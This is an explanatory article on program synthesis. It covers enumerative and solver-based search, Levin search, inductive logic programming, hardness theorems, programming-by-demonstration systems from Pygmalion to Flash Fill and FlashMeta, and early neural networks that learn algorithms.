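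Researchers have since made the search much faster. Meyer and Tepe (2025), in *Oriented Metrics for Bottom-Up Enumerative Synthesis*, discard expressions whose outputs are too far from the target. If the target is "POPL" and the only operation is joining strings, "PO" may help and "POP" is closer, but nothing longer than "POPL" can be part of the answer, so its distance is infinite. The user sets the distance limit, and a limit that is too strict can discard an expression the answer needs. Their solver, Merlin, was 27 times faster than the best previous one on operations over strings of bits, and 75 times faster than an earlier system, Blaze, on Blaze's own text tasks. In the unpruned count above, going from seven operators to eight multiplies the work by 50, so a 75-fold speed-up would allow about one more operator, or somewhat more in a search that already prunes.

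Some pruning slows the search down. *Modelling Program Spaces in Program Synthesis with Constraints* (2025) tested rules that forbid redundant programs. The rules greatly shrank the search space, but on small spaces plain enumeration was faster because applying the rules took longer than trying the programs.

Another tactic is to split the problem. In an example from the MIT lecture, a program must compute the lower end of a range of values from a to b after the range is multiplied by c. Enumeration quickly finds that a × c is right on some of the examples and b × c on the others. A second small search finds that the test c > 0 separates the two groups. The system then assembles "if c > 0 then a × c, else b × c" without searching for an expression that large. This works only when the answer divides into simple cases.

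Enumeration can also run from the top down, starting with a blank, filling it with "something + something", and then filling in each "something" the same way. An unfinished expression has no outputs to compare, so the search can discard few candidates. Top-down search does better when it works backwards from the answer. If the output "POPL" is two strings joined together and the first is "PO", the second must be "PL". Microsoft's FlashMeta framework uses this idea in a general deductive search.

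### Letting a constraint solver choose

A system can avoid trying programs one at a time by describing all of them to a constraint solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of logical conditions. Sketch, which pioneered this approach in 2006, uses the solver to fill holes that a programmer leaves in a program.

The example in the slides of Le Goues (2020) comes from compiler design. The aim is to compute 4r + 1, where r is the number in a machine register, and the available instruction multiplies one argument by 4 and adds another. The program is therefore 4·□ + □, where each hole is either r or a whole number. Asking the solver for a choice that works for every r at once is expensive. Counterexample-guided synthesis asks for less:

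1. Pick one input, say r = 0, for which the answer should be 1. The solver may fill the holes with 0 and 1, since 4·0 + 1 = 1.
2. Look for an input on which this candidate is wrong. At r = 1 the answer should be 5, and the candidate still gives 1.
3. Solve again with both inputs. Two constants can't give both 1 and 5. Putting r in the right-hand hole alone would need 4·□ = 1 at r = 0, which no whole number satisfies, and r in both holes gives 0 there. What remains is r on the left and 1 on the right.
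4. Look again for a wrong input. There is none, so 4·r + 1 is the answer.

Each counterexample rules out every way of filling the holes that fails on it, so the solver doesn't have to try them one by one. In practice, the check in step 2 usually covers only inputs up to some limit.

The same loop works with other kinds of search. Gulwani and colleagues trace a bottom-up search for the larger of two numbers. Given only that the answer for (0, 1) is 1, the search proposes y. The counterexample (1, 0) changes its proposal to the constant 1, (0, 0) changes it to x + y, and (1, 1) changes it to "if x ≤ y then y, else x", which is correct. This task is a standard example of syntax-guided synthesis, or SyGuS, a common format in which the user supplies a grammar and a logical formula that the result must satisfy. SyGuS led to an annual competition, and Meyer and Tepe report that most of the successful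 solvers enumerate bottom-up.

The loop needs a formula or an existing slow program that gives the right answer for any input. Program induction has only the examples, and running a candidate on ten of them takes almost no time. The loop therefore helps mainly when there are thousands of examples and the solver can work with a few at a time.

Solvers have made much larger searches possible, but they have not made synthesis general. Gulwani and colleagues report that the best superoptimiser of 2017, a tool that looks for a faster version of a given piece of machine code, could handle a space of 10⁷⁹ programs. Finding an expert's version of MD5, a standard function that computes a short fingerprint of a file, would mean handling 10⁵⁹⁴³. The five-operator language above has roughly that many expressions with 45 and 3,300 operators, respectively.

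### Rationing time, and breeding programs

Arithmetic always finishes, but a program with a loop may not, and a search that waits for it to finish may never end. Leonid Levin described a way around this in 1973, in the paper where he developed the theory of NP-completeness independently of Stephen Cook. Levin search works in rounds. In round k it runs every program of ℓ bits, for each ℓ up to k, for 2^(k−ℓ) steps. Shorter programs get more steps, and each program gets twice as many in the next round. If no program is the beginning of a longer one, as in Solomonoff's prior, round k takes at most 2^k steps in total. A program of ℓ bits that needs t steps therefore finishes before the search has taken 4·2^ℓ·t steps.

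Levin search never permanently rules out a program, so if one exists whose output it can check, it will find one. But the search time includes a factor of 2^ℓ for a program of ℓ bits. If the program takes 1,000 steps and the computer runs a billion steps a second, the search takes at most about four seconds for a 20-bit program, 51 days for a 40-bit program, and 146,000 years for a 60-bit program. The one-line Python program for prime factors has about 70 characters, or 560 bits as plain text. Even an encoding ten times as compact would leave it near the limit of what the search can find.

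Genetic programming gives up any guarantee of success so that it can search larger spaces of programs. As Chaudhuri summarises in *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis*, it keeps a pool of candidate programs and changes the pool step by step through mutation, which alters part of one program, and crossover, which exchanges parts between two. Programs that score well on the examples are more likely to survive and be combined. Take the examples f(2, 3) = 10 and f(4, 1) = 20 again, and suppose the pool contains x × (1 + 1) and x + y. Replacing 1 + 1 in the first program with the second gives x × (x + y), which fits both examples.

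The difficulty is keeping those two programs in the pool until they are combined. Neither gets an example right, so a score that counts correct outputs rates them as low as almost everything else. If the score measures total error instead, they are off by 18 and 20, but y × y + 1 is also off by 18 and gets one example exactly right, though it doesn't help reach the answer. Genetic programming works when being nearly right is a sign of being on the right path. It does not try every program, so it has no fixed limit on program size, but it may miss an answer with only three operators. Researchers disagree about how far its benchmark results generalize. A related method changes a single program at random, keeps most changes that improve the score, and occasionally keeps one that makes it worse, to avoid getting stuck.

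### Learning from a failed rule

Inductive logic programming can make inferences from a wrong answer that the methods above can't. Early systems such as FOIL started from a general rule and added conditions until it covered no counterexamples. Aleph narrowed the choice of conditions by starting from a single positive example and the most specific rule that covers it. Popper, which Andrew Cropper and Rolf Morel published in 2021, repeatedly generates a program, tests it and constrains the search.

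Suppose the background facts are that Ann is a parent of Bob and Bob is a parent of Cat. The examples are that Ann is a grandparent of Cat and is not a grandparent of Bob. Popper might generate the rule "A is a grandparent of B if A is a parent of someone". This rule is too general because it wrongly makes Ann a grandparent of Bob. Any more general program would make the same mistake, so Popper adds a constraint that excludes them all. If it next tries "A is a grandparent of B if A is a parent of B", the rule fails to make Ann a grandparent of Cat. Adding conditions to a rule can only make it cover fewer cases, so Popper also excludes every rule that extends this one. After a few rounds, little remains besides "A is a grandparent of B if A is a parent of C and C is a parent of B". The method is still guaranteed to find the smallest program that fits the examples.

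David Cerna, in the seminar report by Schmid and colleagues, describes constraints that a system can find without testing programs that fail. Suppose the facts describe three towns joined by one-way roads in a circle, from a to b, b to c and c to a. A rule that requires a route of four roads is no more restrictive than one that requires three, because after three roads the traveller is back at the start. The system can work this out from the facts and exclude longer rules before the search begins. It can also exclude rules that differ from others only in their variable names.

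Cerna lists very large programs and competitive scores on the ARC puzzles among the results of Popper's approach. The large programs came from joining small rules into big ones. As with the multiplied range, size is not an obstacle when a system can find the pieces separately, so the number of conditions in a learned rule is a poor guide to how hard the rule was to find.

### The price of a larger language

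In all these methods, a language with few operations is quick to search but can't express most of the programs people want, while a general language can express them all but allows too many programs to search. Gulwani and colleagues call for a balance between the two, and the counts above show the drawback of each.

Suppose the wanted program takes seven operators in the five-operator language, which has 220 billion expressions of that size. If the designer adds a sixth operator that does in one step what took six, the program needs only two operators. The new language has 1,944 expressions of that size, so the search finds the program about 100 million times sooner. Programs that don't benefit from the new operator become harder to find, but only by a factor of 3.6 at seven operators. If the designer doesn't know which operator will help and adds twenty, that factor rises to 78,125.

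The gain therefore depends on the designer knowing in advance what the programs will need. Flash Fill's language, for example, has much of the solution built in. Its central operation extracts the text between two positions, each defined by what is on either side of it. To get 4417 out of "Ticket [4417] open", the program extracts everything from just after the first opening bracket to just before the first closing one. In a language that could only read characters and count, the same job would take two loops and a variable or two. The designers had noticed that people's text tasks depend on landmarks such as brackets, words and spaces, so they designed the language to use them.

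A designer can sometimes reuse all or part of an existing language. For a new one, Gulwani and colleagues suggest writing programs by hand for a range of tasks and picking out the patterns they share. They call designing a good language "often the first non-trivial idea" in building a synthesizer. A designer who works this way has solved a sample of the tasks before the machine starts, and the machine recombines the parts. This is still useful, because the user who types an example could not have recombined them. But the system's success on such tasks partly reflects its designers' ability to solve them.

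A language designed for one domain can't handle many tasks outside it. Flash Fill's original language builds its output from pieces of the input and fixed text, so it cannot add two numbers. Microsoft's researchers extended it to look values up in tables. They also wrote FlashExtract, a language for pulling data out of text files, and FlashRelate, a language for turning untidy spreadsheets into proper tables. Each new kind of task needed a new language designed by experts.

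A designer can also change how the examples are written down. *Towards Bottom-Up Enumeration in miniKanren via Pruning and Memoization* (2026) contrasts its own pruning with a method by Hocquette and Cropper, which breaks each example into separate facts about positions. Reversing a list normally takes recursion, but describing it by position takes one line: in a list of n elements, element i of the output is element n + 1 − i of the input. Here too, someone had to realize that the examples should be described by position. Other researchers have tried to make the machine learn useful operations itself, or have trained neural networks to predict which ones a task needs.

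### What the hardness theorems prove

The growth of a search shows only that one method is slow. Complexity theorists have asked whether any method could be fast. As evidence that none exists, they usually prove that a problem is NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

In 1991, Ker-I Ko posed the problem of deciding, given strings labeled yes or no, a size s and a time limit, whether some program of at most s bits reproduces all the labels within the limit. Ko also proved that the most common type of argument could not show this problem to be NP-hard. *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (Hirahara, 2022) uses another type of argument to prove that, if the translation between problems may use random numbers, it is NP-hard to distinguish two cases. In the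 first, a fast program of s bits gets every label right. In the second, every program of that size, or even somewhat larger, does barely better than random guessing, however long it runs.

In these hard cases, the standard method for solving linear equations easily finds some rule that fits, but deciding whether a short one exists is hard. A learner that has to settle for a long rule needs more examples. Hirahara's theorem therefore rules out any fast method that always finds a short program when one exists, unless NP problems are easy for computers that can use random numbers.

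Two years earlier, Ilango's *Constant Depth Formula and Partial Function Versions of MCSP are Hard* had studied the same question for circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. Given a table of all N possible inputs, with the output filled in for some and left blank for the rest, the task is to decide whether a circuit of a given size agrees with the filled entries. Program induction always has such blanks, and they can make a great difference. For one kind of flowchart, which tests the input bits in a fixed order, *Partial Minimum Branching Program Size Problem* (2024) notes that a fast method finds the smallest flowchart for a complete table, but gives evidence that the problem is hard for a table with blanks.

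Both of those hardness results rest on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which stated that 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula can be true, takes time at least 2^(cn) for n variables and some fixed c above 0. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that ETH is false. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), published in Computational Complexity, explains that results that assumed ETH lose their support, but their conclusions may still be true. Ilango's circuit problem is still known to be NP-hard, because Hirahara proved this without ETH. *ETH-Hardness of Learning Monotone Circuits and Approximating Their Size*, by Cavalar, de Rezende and colleagues, assumed a version of ETH that covers algorithms using random numbers, and the proof refutes that version too.

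| Hardness result | Problem | Assumption | After October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hirahara | Is there a short program that fits the examples? | NP problems are hard even with random numbers | stands |
| Hirahara | Is there a small circuit that fits a table with gaps? | the same | stands |
| Ilango | The same circuit problem, with a specific lower bound on the time, N^Ω(log log N) | ETH | bound has lost its support |
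| *Partial Minimum Branching Program Size Problem* | Smallest ordered flowchart for a table with gaps | ETH | has lost its support |
| Cavalar and colleagues | Learning formulas that use only AND and OR | ETH with random numbers | has lost its support |

The refutation does not directly help program synthesis, even though many synthesizers hand their work to solvers for problems like 3-SAT. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the new algorithm does nothing cleverer than trying every possibility until a problem has 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. The algorithm is also specific to satisfiability. Fortnow points out that it gives nothing new for other famous NP problems such as the travelling salesman, because translating them into 3-SAT produces too many variables.

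Even the theorems that stand do not show that the tasks people care about are hard. NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so no fast method handles every input, but one may handle nearly all the inputs that arise in practice. Satisfiability is NP-hard, yet synthesizers routinely rely on solvers that handle large practical instances of it. Hirahara's hard cases hide random functions with a kind of encryption, which ordinary tasks such as renaming files do not involve. The usual theory of learning also concerns the worst case, since it requires a learner to succeed for every possible distribution of examples, and a hardness proof may choose a difficult one.

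Nobody knows how to show that a problem is hard on typical inputs from the fact that it is hard in the worst case. Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness*, say this is why hardness results for statistical problems have usually assumed average-case hardness from the start. According to Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, it is an open question whether problems that are hard in the worst case stay hard on typical inputs. Hirahara's theorem comes fairly close to this question. If the programs in its second situation could be larger than s by a factor of 1.01n, where n is the length of the input strings, instead of the slowly growing factor he proved, it would follow that hard NP problems are also hard on average.

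Some program induction is hard in the typical case, if cryptography works. A cipher with its key filled in is a short program, and anyone who could infer a working copy of it from messages and their encrypted versions would have broken it. Goldberg and colleagues consider the general problem, learning any circuit of moderate size, intractable under standard cryptographic conjectures, but they think more restricted tasks are more likely to have fast methods. Tidying a column of names is a very restricted task, and so are most programming tasks, because people write programs that other people can understand. No theorem establishes how hard it is to find such programs. The 220 billion expressions are an obstacle to a search that doesn't use information about which ones people tend to write.

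## Programming by demonstration, from Pygmalion to Flash Fill

Users can shrink the search by showing the machine how they do a task as well as its result. In programming by demonstration, a person does part of a repetitive job in an ordinary application while the system records the steps. The system then generalises the recording into a program that does the rest. A macro recorder is a crude version that replays the recorded keystrokes exactly, so it cannot number a shopping list, where every line needs a different number. Programming by example, as in Flash Fill, uses only the inputs and the finished outputs.

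### The same edit, done both ways

Suppose a column contains "Ada Lovelace", "Alan Turing" and "John von Neumann", and the user wants "Lovelace, A.", "Turing, A." and "Neumann, J." in the next one. To demonstrate the first row, the user copies "Lovelace", types a comma and a space, copies the "A" and types a full stop. The recording is an execution trace that divides the output into four pieces and shows which the user typed, which the user copied, and where in the input each copied piece came from.

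A demonstration that copies the surname and initial from "Ada Lovelace" does not settle how to find them in other rows. Suppose a program can locate a place in a text by counting characters from the left or right end. If the place is the edge of a word, the program can also use the start or end of the nth word, counted from the left or right. "Lovelace" then starts four characters from the left, eight from the right, at the start of the second word and at the start of the last word. Its end can also be described in four ways, so there are 16 ways to copy it. The initial can be copied in 8 ways, so 128 programs fit the demonstration.

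If the user simply types "Lovelace, A." beside the name, the system no longer has a record of where one piece ends and the next begins, or of which pieces are copies. A string of 12 characters can be cut into pieces in 2¹¹, or 2,048, ways, and the space after the comma might be a typed space or a copy of the one between "Ada" and "Lovelace". In the same small language, about 5.5 billion programs fit this single example.

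Gulwani (2011), in *Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples*, objects that learning from a trace requires the user to spell out the whole transformation, and that the result depends on the order in which the user works. If the user types an "A" instead of copying it, the recording puts an "A" in every row. Researchers still use traces where they can get them, including to train neural networks.

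### From Pygmalion to SMARTedit

*Pygmalion* (Smith, 1975), a Stanford report, describes a visual programming system in which people demonstrated an algorithm on the screen instead of writing it in a programming language. The system introduced both programming by demonstration and the icon. In a later commentary, Smith wrote that icons had become widely accepted, while programming by demonstration was "still waiting for a practical system to show its validity".

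Many people tried to build systems that learn programs from demonstrations. Brad Myers's Peridot let designers create user interfaces by demonstration. Allen Cypher built Eager for chores such as pasting a weekly meeting into every Monday of a calendar or changing the italics in a bibliography to quotation marks (*Eager*). Eager constantly monitored the user's actions, and when it detected a repetition, it wrote a program to continue it. Cypher's 1993 collection *Watch What I Do* describes 18 such systems.

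Most of these systems generalised using rules of thumb that their designers had written for one application. In *Programming by demonstration using version space algebra*, Lau, Wolfman and colleagues (2001) replaced the rules with a general method and tried it in a text editor called SMARTedit. They treated each step of a demonstration as a separate example, with the editor's state before the step as the input and its state afterwards as the output. The state consisted of the text, the cursor position, the clipboard and the selection. SMARTedit ignored the keystrokes in between, so a user who overshot a word and moved back left the same record as one who went straight to it.

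The system also has to know where one repetition ends and the next begins. In the standard version of SMARTedit, the user pressed a button before and after each repetition. The team tried to do without the buttons by keeping hypotheses for every possible starting point and length, but the number of sets of hypotheses then grew with the cube of the number of recorded actions. It never stopped growing, because every new action might be the start of a new task.

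### How version space algebra works

For rules with yes-or-no outputs, Tom Mitchell had devised a compact way to store a version space, the set of programs that still fit the examples. Lau and colleagues extended it to functions with any kind of output, and added operations for building large version spaces from small ones. A union holds alternatives, such as the four ways to specify where "Lovelace" starts. A join combines parts that a program needs together, such as a start and an end, or the first step and the second.

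The saving comes from joins whose parts are independent, meaning that any start that fits can go with any end that fits. The system then stores the four starts and the four ends, eight descriptions in all, instead of the 16 combinations. Storage therefore grows with the sum of the list lengths, while the number of programs grows with their product. When a new example arrives, the system checks each list separately and removes whatever no longer fits.

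The lists shrink down the column of names. "Alan Turing" rules out starting the surname four characters from the left or eight from the right, but "second word" and "last word" still fit. "John von Neumann" rules out "second word".

| After demonstrating | Ways to copy the surname | Ways to copy the initial | Programs that fit | Descriptions stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada Lovelace | 4 × 4 = 16 | 4 × 2 = 8 | 128 | 14 |
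| Alan Turing | 2 × 3 = 6 | 3 × 1 = 3 | 18 | 9 |
| John von Neumann | 1 × 2 = 2 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 4 | 6 |

The last four programs differ only in whether they use "end of the last word" or "end of the text", and "start of the first word" or "start of the text". Their outputs differ only when a name has something stray before or after it, such as a trailing full stop.

SMARTedit stored the possible searches for a piece of text even more compactly. If the user moves the cursor to just before "<!--", which opens a comment in a web page, the target might be "<", "<!", "<!-" or any longer string that starts there. SMARTedit kept only the shortest and longest candidates, because every string between them also fits. A second example shortens the longest candidate to the opening text that both places share. If the user skipped an earlier "<" on the way, the shortest candidate grows, because a search for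 "<" would have stopped there.

In some joins, the parts depend on each other. For example, a step that pastes text makes sense only after one that cuts or copies it. The designer can check every combination, which is slow, or treat the parts as independent and accept some impossible programs.

Several programs usually fit the examples, so SMARTedit gave each a prior probability and offered the most probable result first. The prior could lead to wrong guesses, as in a task where the user deletes the comments from a web page. The first comment followed the word "sample", and on the second round SMARTedit moved the cursor to the end of the word "example". The prior gave five-character search strings the highest probability, so "ample" outranked the four-character "<!--". The user asked for another guess, which was right, and by the third comment SMARTedit gave the correct move a probability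 of 93 per cent.

Lau and colleagues tested the editor on 30 repetitive tasks, and a team member gave the demonstrations. It learned nine of the tasks from one repetition and nine more from two. The worst case, converting an array of numbers, took 19 repetitions because the first irregular item was the nineteenth. If the user had shown that item earlier, three would have been enough.

Six computer science undergraduates then did a series of tasks both with SMARTedit and by hand. Once they had some practice, SMARTedit mostly saved them effort, and the five who filled in a questionnaire said they would use it again. But a novice broke even with working by hand only at about 15 repetitions, while two experienced users, both from the team, broke even at five. One task needed a nested loop, and the user had to tell SMARTedit when to leave the inner loop. Only one student finished that task with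 SMARTedit.

### Why users stayed away

Seven years later none of these systems had caught on. In *Why PBD Systems Fail*, Lau (2008) blamed usability more than learning accuracy, drawing on SMARTedit and two IBM systems, Sheepdog and CoScripter. Sheepdog learned a procedure from several recordings of experts repairing the network settings of Windows laptops. CoScripter recorded what a person did on the web, such as searching for a house, and turned it into a list of steps in plain English that colleagues could run or edit.

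The most troubling failures were those that users missed. CoScripter interpreted each line of a script by rules of thumb, and one wrong click in the middle usually made the later steps go wrong too. It still reported that it had finished, and few users watched closely enough to notice the error. SMARTedit's failures were easier to see, but if the user made a mistake while demonstrating, or wanted something its language could not express, no program fitted the demonstrations and the user had to start again.

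Correcting a system was hard even when the user knew what was wrong. SMARTedit's users could see that it had learned "set the font size to 12" and wanted to change the number, but they had to give another demonstration. Correcting Sheepdog required a complete new recording and retraining.

Sheepdog's users could also find out what a procedure would do only by running it. The system administrators it was meant for worried that they might send a client a procedure that wiped the hard disk, and Lau points out that 99 per cent accuracy is little comfort if the other 1 per cent is destructive. McDaniel had similarly called machine learning in such systems temperamental, unreliable and mysterious to the untrained.

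Lau's last two points concern how automation fits into a person's work. Early versions of Sheepdog assumed that everything on the screen belonged to the task, so an instant message could disrupt them. Automation also has to save more effort than it takes to start, teach and watch. SMARTedit was a separate editor, and people would not switch to it for a quick edit. Some of CoScripter's users said that finding the right script took longer than doing the job by hand.

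CoScripter partly addressed the complaint about trust, since people could read its scripts before running them, but a step could still be misread. A later version of SMARTedit, for a word processor based on OpenOffice, would have removed the need to switch editors, but IBM never released it.

### Flash Fill asks for less

Sumit Gulwani, at Microsoft, began with the help forums where Excel users ask for formulas. Text processing was one of the most common problems there, and people usually described what they wanted by giving a few inputs and outputs. An expert would reply with a formula, the user would find a row where it failed, and a few rounds of this could take days. In one case the expert's first formula took the 12 characters after a closing bracket, the second looked for a hyphen, and the third looked for the format of a phone number. Gulwani set out to replace the expert. Citing Lau,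 he argued that people find it easier to supply finished outputs than demonstrations.

This choice brings back the 5.5 billion programs, which Flash Fill handles by combining a restricted language with a version of Lau's algebra. A program joins fixed text to pieces extracted from the input, and it may also repeat a step in a loop or begin by choosing among several cases. The patterns that mark where a piece starts and ends are sequences of simple types such as "digits" or "capital letters". A pattern can't contain alternatives ("this or that"), because the system could then no longer list the patterns that match efficiently.

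The algorithm has four steps:

1. For each example, mark every place where the output could be cut, including both ends, and draw an arrow from each mark to every later one. "Lovelace, A." has 13 marks and 78 arrows. On each arrow, store all the ways of producing that stretch of the output, either as fixed text or from the input. Every route from the first mark to the last is now a set of programs that fit, so 78 lists hold all 5.5 billion.
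2. Intersect the graphs from different examples, which keeps only the programs that fit them all.
3. If nothing is left, sort the examples into as few groups as possible, each with its own programs, and look for a test that separates the groups. Given phone numbers with and without an area code, for instance, the program checks whether the cell contains three groups of digits, and adds "425" if it doesn't.
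4. Rank the surviving programs, and run them on the remaining rows.

Because the system keeps many programs instead of one, it can also find the rows where their outputs differ. Gulwani's prototype highlighted those cells and let the user pick another answer or type a new one. It only had to resolve differences for rows in the spreadsheet. It could also sometimes catch a mistake in the user's example. When a user turned "Kimberly Jones" into "Kimberley, J.", the system found no sensible rule that separated this row from the others, and suggested "Kimberly, J." instead.

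The prototype took less than a tenth of a second on average on more than 100 problems from the forums and the Excel team. Most problems took one round if the user began with an example of each format in the column, and none took more than four rounds or ten examples. Gulwani found no problem that the language could express but the algorithm could not solve. Most of the tasks the language could not express depended on meaning, such as turning a date into a day of the week.

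In one example from the same paper, a colleague wanted page counts only for links in the "pictures" folder. The prototype filled the column correctly, but the program it had found tested whether the link contained at least six slashes, which happened to be true of only the picture links. The program would have counted an equally deep page in another folder as a picture, and the user would have had no reason to suspect the mistake.

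### Working backwards in general

Each tool related to Flash Fill needed its own language and its own algorithm. Gulwani had spent a year building a robust prototype of Flash Fill, and the Excel team had taken another six months to turn it into a product. Polozov and Gulwani (2015) noticed in *FlashMeta* that most of these algorithms worked backward from the desired output to what each part of the program must have produced.

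FlashMeta separates that reasoning from any particular language. For each operation, an expert writes a rule that runs the operation in reverse. Suppose the input is "323-708-7700" and the output is "(323) 708-7700". If the last operation joined two strings, the first string must be one of 13 beginnings of the output. If the system assumes the first string was "(323) ", the second must be "708-7700", and the system can apply the same rule to split that string again. Many branches of this search reach the same stretch of text, so the system solves each stretch once and reuses the answer. This automatically produces the graph of arrows that Gulwani had to design for Flash Fill.

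Microsoft's product teams built five tools this way. Where an earlier version existed, development was about seven times faster on average than it had been for that version. Flash Fill shrank from 12,000 lines of code to 3,000. The rebuilt FlashExtract, which pulls data out of text files, was slower than the original, with a median running time of 0.6 seconds on 139 tests against 0.3, but it was fast enough for Microsoft to ship.

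The method depends on operations that are easy to reverse. Joining strings is easy to reverse because the parts are visible in the result. Reversing a multiplication means factoring the product, which is slow for large numbers. If the bitwise "or" of two 32-bit numbers is all ones, it could have come from any of 3³² pairs, or nearly two quadrillion. Polozov and Gulwani recommend other solvers for such cases. They also surveyed 15 earlier tools for learning programs and found that 12 took input-output examples and only three took traces.

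### Choosing among the programs that fit

According to Polozov and Gulwani, a typical language of this kind may contain up to 10³⁰ programs that fit the user's examples, so the ranking largely determines whether the first answer is right. Gulwani ranked programs by hand-written preferences, favoring fewer pieces, positions defined by the surrounding text over those defined by a fixed number of characters, and text copied from the input over fixed text.

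Singh and Gulwani, in *Predicting a Correct Program in Programming by Example*, show how such preferences conflict. One user wanted "Mr." before each name and typed "Mr. Roger" beside "Roger". More than ten million programs fit that example. Some of them copy the "r" in "Mr." from the end of "Roger", and would turn "Simon" into "Mn. Simon". Treating single letters as fixed text avoids this error, but it fails for another user, who typed "M.Sipser" beside "Mark Sipser", because that "M" has to come from the input.

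They therefore trained the ranking on real tasks. The ranking scores each program by features such as the length of a copied piece, whether the pieces next to it are fixed text, and how often people need that kind of pattern. They trained it only to put some correct program above all the incorrect ones, because any correct program fills the column correctly. On more than 175 tasks from the Excel team and the forums, the average number of examples needed fell from 4.17 with the hand-written preferences to 1.48, and one example was enough for 74 per cent of the tasks.

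The ranking makes up for the uninformative examples that people tend to give, as they did in Hocquette and colleagues' experiment.

### Why this one shipped

Flash Fill has been in Excel since the 2013 version. Its narrow task made it easier to build, since outputs made of pieces of the input are easy to work backwards from. The narrow task also removed most of Lau's complaints. The user is already in Excel and types an entry that the column needed anyway, so a failed attempt wastes almost no effort. Nobody has to start a recording or mark where a repetition ends. The results appear beside the data they came from, and the user corrects a wrong one by typing over it, which also gives the system a new example.

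Users still do not normally see the program, so they have to trust the results or check them, and a mistake like the one about slashes is easy to miss in a column of 10,000 rows. But that mistake affects only one column of text, whereas a wrong step in Sheepdog could damage a client's computer.

Tools related to Flash Fill found more specialised uses. Gulwani and Jain's *Programming by Examples* describes FlashExtract as a command in Windows PowerShell and as part of a Microsoft service for analysing log files. It also describes Refazer, which learns from a teacher's corrections to a few students' programs and applies the same fix to the programs of other students who made the same mistake.

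### Recordings for language-model agents

Demonstration has become attractive again because agents built on language models can operate browsers and desktop applications. A person can record a routine for such an agent when describing it would be tedious. Demonstrations are still ambiguous, as they were in SMARTedit. A click on the fourth row may mean "the fourth row", "the newest invoice" or "the one that is overdue". A language model has a much better prior for this choice than a preference for five-character strings. It can recognize a comment in a web page, so it is unlikely to infer that the user was searching for "ample".

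A better prior helps less with failures that nobody notices. If an agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, it completes a 20-step routine without a mistake 82 per cent of the time. An agent that looks at the screen before each step may cope with the pop-up message that stopped Sheepdog, or notice a mistake and recover. But if it works out its actions afresh on every run, the routine exists only as an implicit program, and one successful run doesn't guarantee the next. If it instead writes the routine as a script, as CoScripter did, the user can read the script, test it on a copy of the data and run the same steps every time. Someone still has to check that the script does what the person who demonstrated the routine intended.

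## Algorithms learned inside neural networks

Between 2014 and 2017, several research groups tried to produce implicit programs. They hoped that a neural network trained on inputs and correct outputs would learn an algorithm, such as long addition, and could then handle inputs of any length.

A neural network turns inputs into outputs by arithmetic with a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. Gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the error on the examples, then adjusts the weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Every setting of the weights is a candidate, so no one has to enumerate expressions. But the method works only if every step of the computation responds smoothly to small changes, and reading an ordinary computer's memory does not, because a program can read cell 7 or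 cell 8 but not a location between them.

### A memory that gradient descent can train

Graves, Wayne and Danihelka (2014), in *Neural Turing Machines*, gave a network a table of 128 memory cells, each holding 20 numbers, and made reading and writing smooth. To read, the network gives each cell i a weight w(i) between 0 and 1, with all the weights adding up to 1. It receives the weighted average of the cells' contents M(i):

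r = Σ w(i) · M(i)

To write, it partly erases each cell and then adds new content:

M(i) ← M(i) · (1 − w(i)·e) + w(i)·a

Here e sets how much to erase and a is what to add. If one cell has nearly all the weight, the operation is almost an ordinary read or write. If the weight is spread over several cells, a small change in the weights changes the result a little, so gradient descent can learn which cells the network should access.

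The network can choose its weights by content, favouring cells that resemble a pattern it has produced, or by location, shifting the previous weights along by one cell. Shifting lets the network step through a list, but it also spreads the weight over neighbouring cells. Suppose all the weight is on one cell, and a shift puts 0.8 on the next cell and 0.1 on each of that cell's neighbours. After a second such shift, the intended cell has only 0.66. The machine therefore sharpens the weights by raising them to a power and rescaling them to sum to 1. Squaring them raises the 0.66 to 0.89.

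Graves and colleagues trained the Neural Turing Machine to copy lists of up to 20 items. It then copied lists of 30 and 50 with very few mistakes, while an LSTM, the standard recurrent network of the time, failed beyond 20. From the memory weights, the researchers could work out that the Neural Turing Machine wrote each item to the next cell, jumped back to the start, and read the cells in order, as a programmer would. At 120 items it produced one item twice, so everything after that was one place late.

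On a harder task, the machine had to copy a list a given number of times, up to ten in training. When the number was higher, it kept copying but lost count, and it signaled the end after every repetition past the eleventh. It also learned to take 20 items with priorities and return the top 16 in sorted order, but the researchers tested it only at that size.

### A grid that grows with the input

In *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms*, Kaiser and Sutskever (2015) argued that the Neural Turing Machine is hard to train because it runs a long chain of sequential steps. Their Neural GPU works in parallel on a grid four cells wide and as long as the input, with 24 numbers in each cell. At each step, every cell computes new contents from its immediate neighbours, using the same weights. The number of steps equals the length of the input, so a longer input needs a larger grid and more steps but no new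 weights. The total work grows with the square of the length, which is enough for long multiplication.

They trained it on about 200,000 random examples, starting with short numbers and moving to longer ones as it improved.

| System and task | Longest input in training | Longest input in testing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Turing Machine, copying | 20 items | 120 items | one item doubled, a few smaller errors |
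| Neural Turing Machine, sorting | 20 items | 20 items | better than an LSTM |
| Neural GPU, copying | 41 symbols | 4,001 symbols | no errors found |
| Neural GPU, sorting 0s and 1s | 41 symbols | 4,001 symbols | no errors found |
| Neural GPU, binary addition | 20 bits | 2,000 bits | no errors found |
| Neural GPU, binary multiplication | 20 bits | 2,000 bits | no errors found |

An LSTM with attention, trained the same way, got 73 per cent of 25-bit additions right and no 100-bit ones. It never learned to multiply even 20-bit numbers. The Neural GPU failed mainly on long multiplication in decimal.

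### Lucky seeds and long carries

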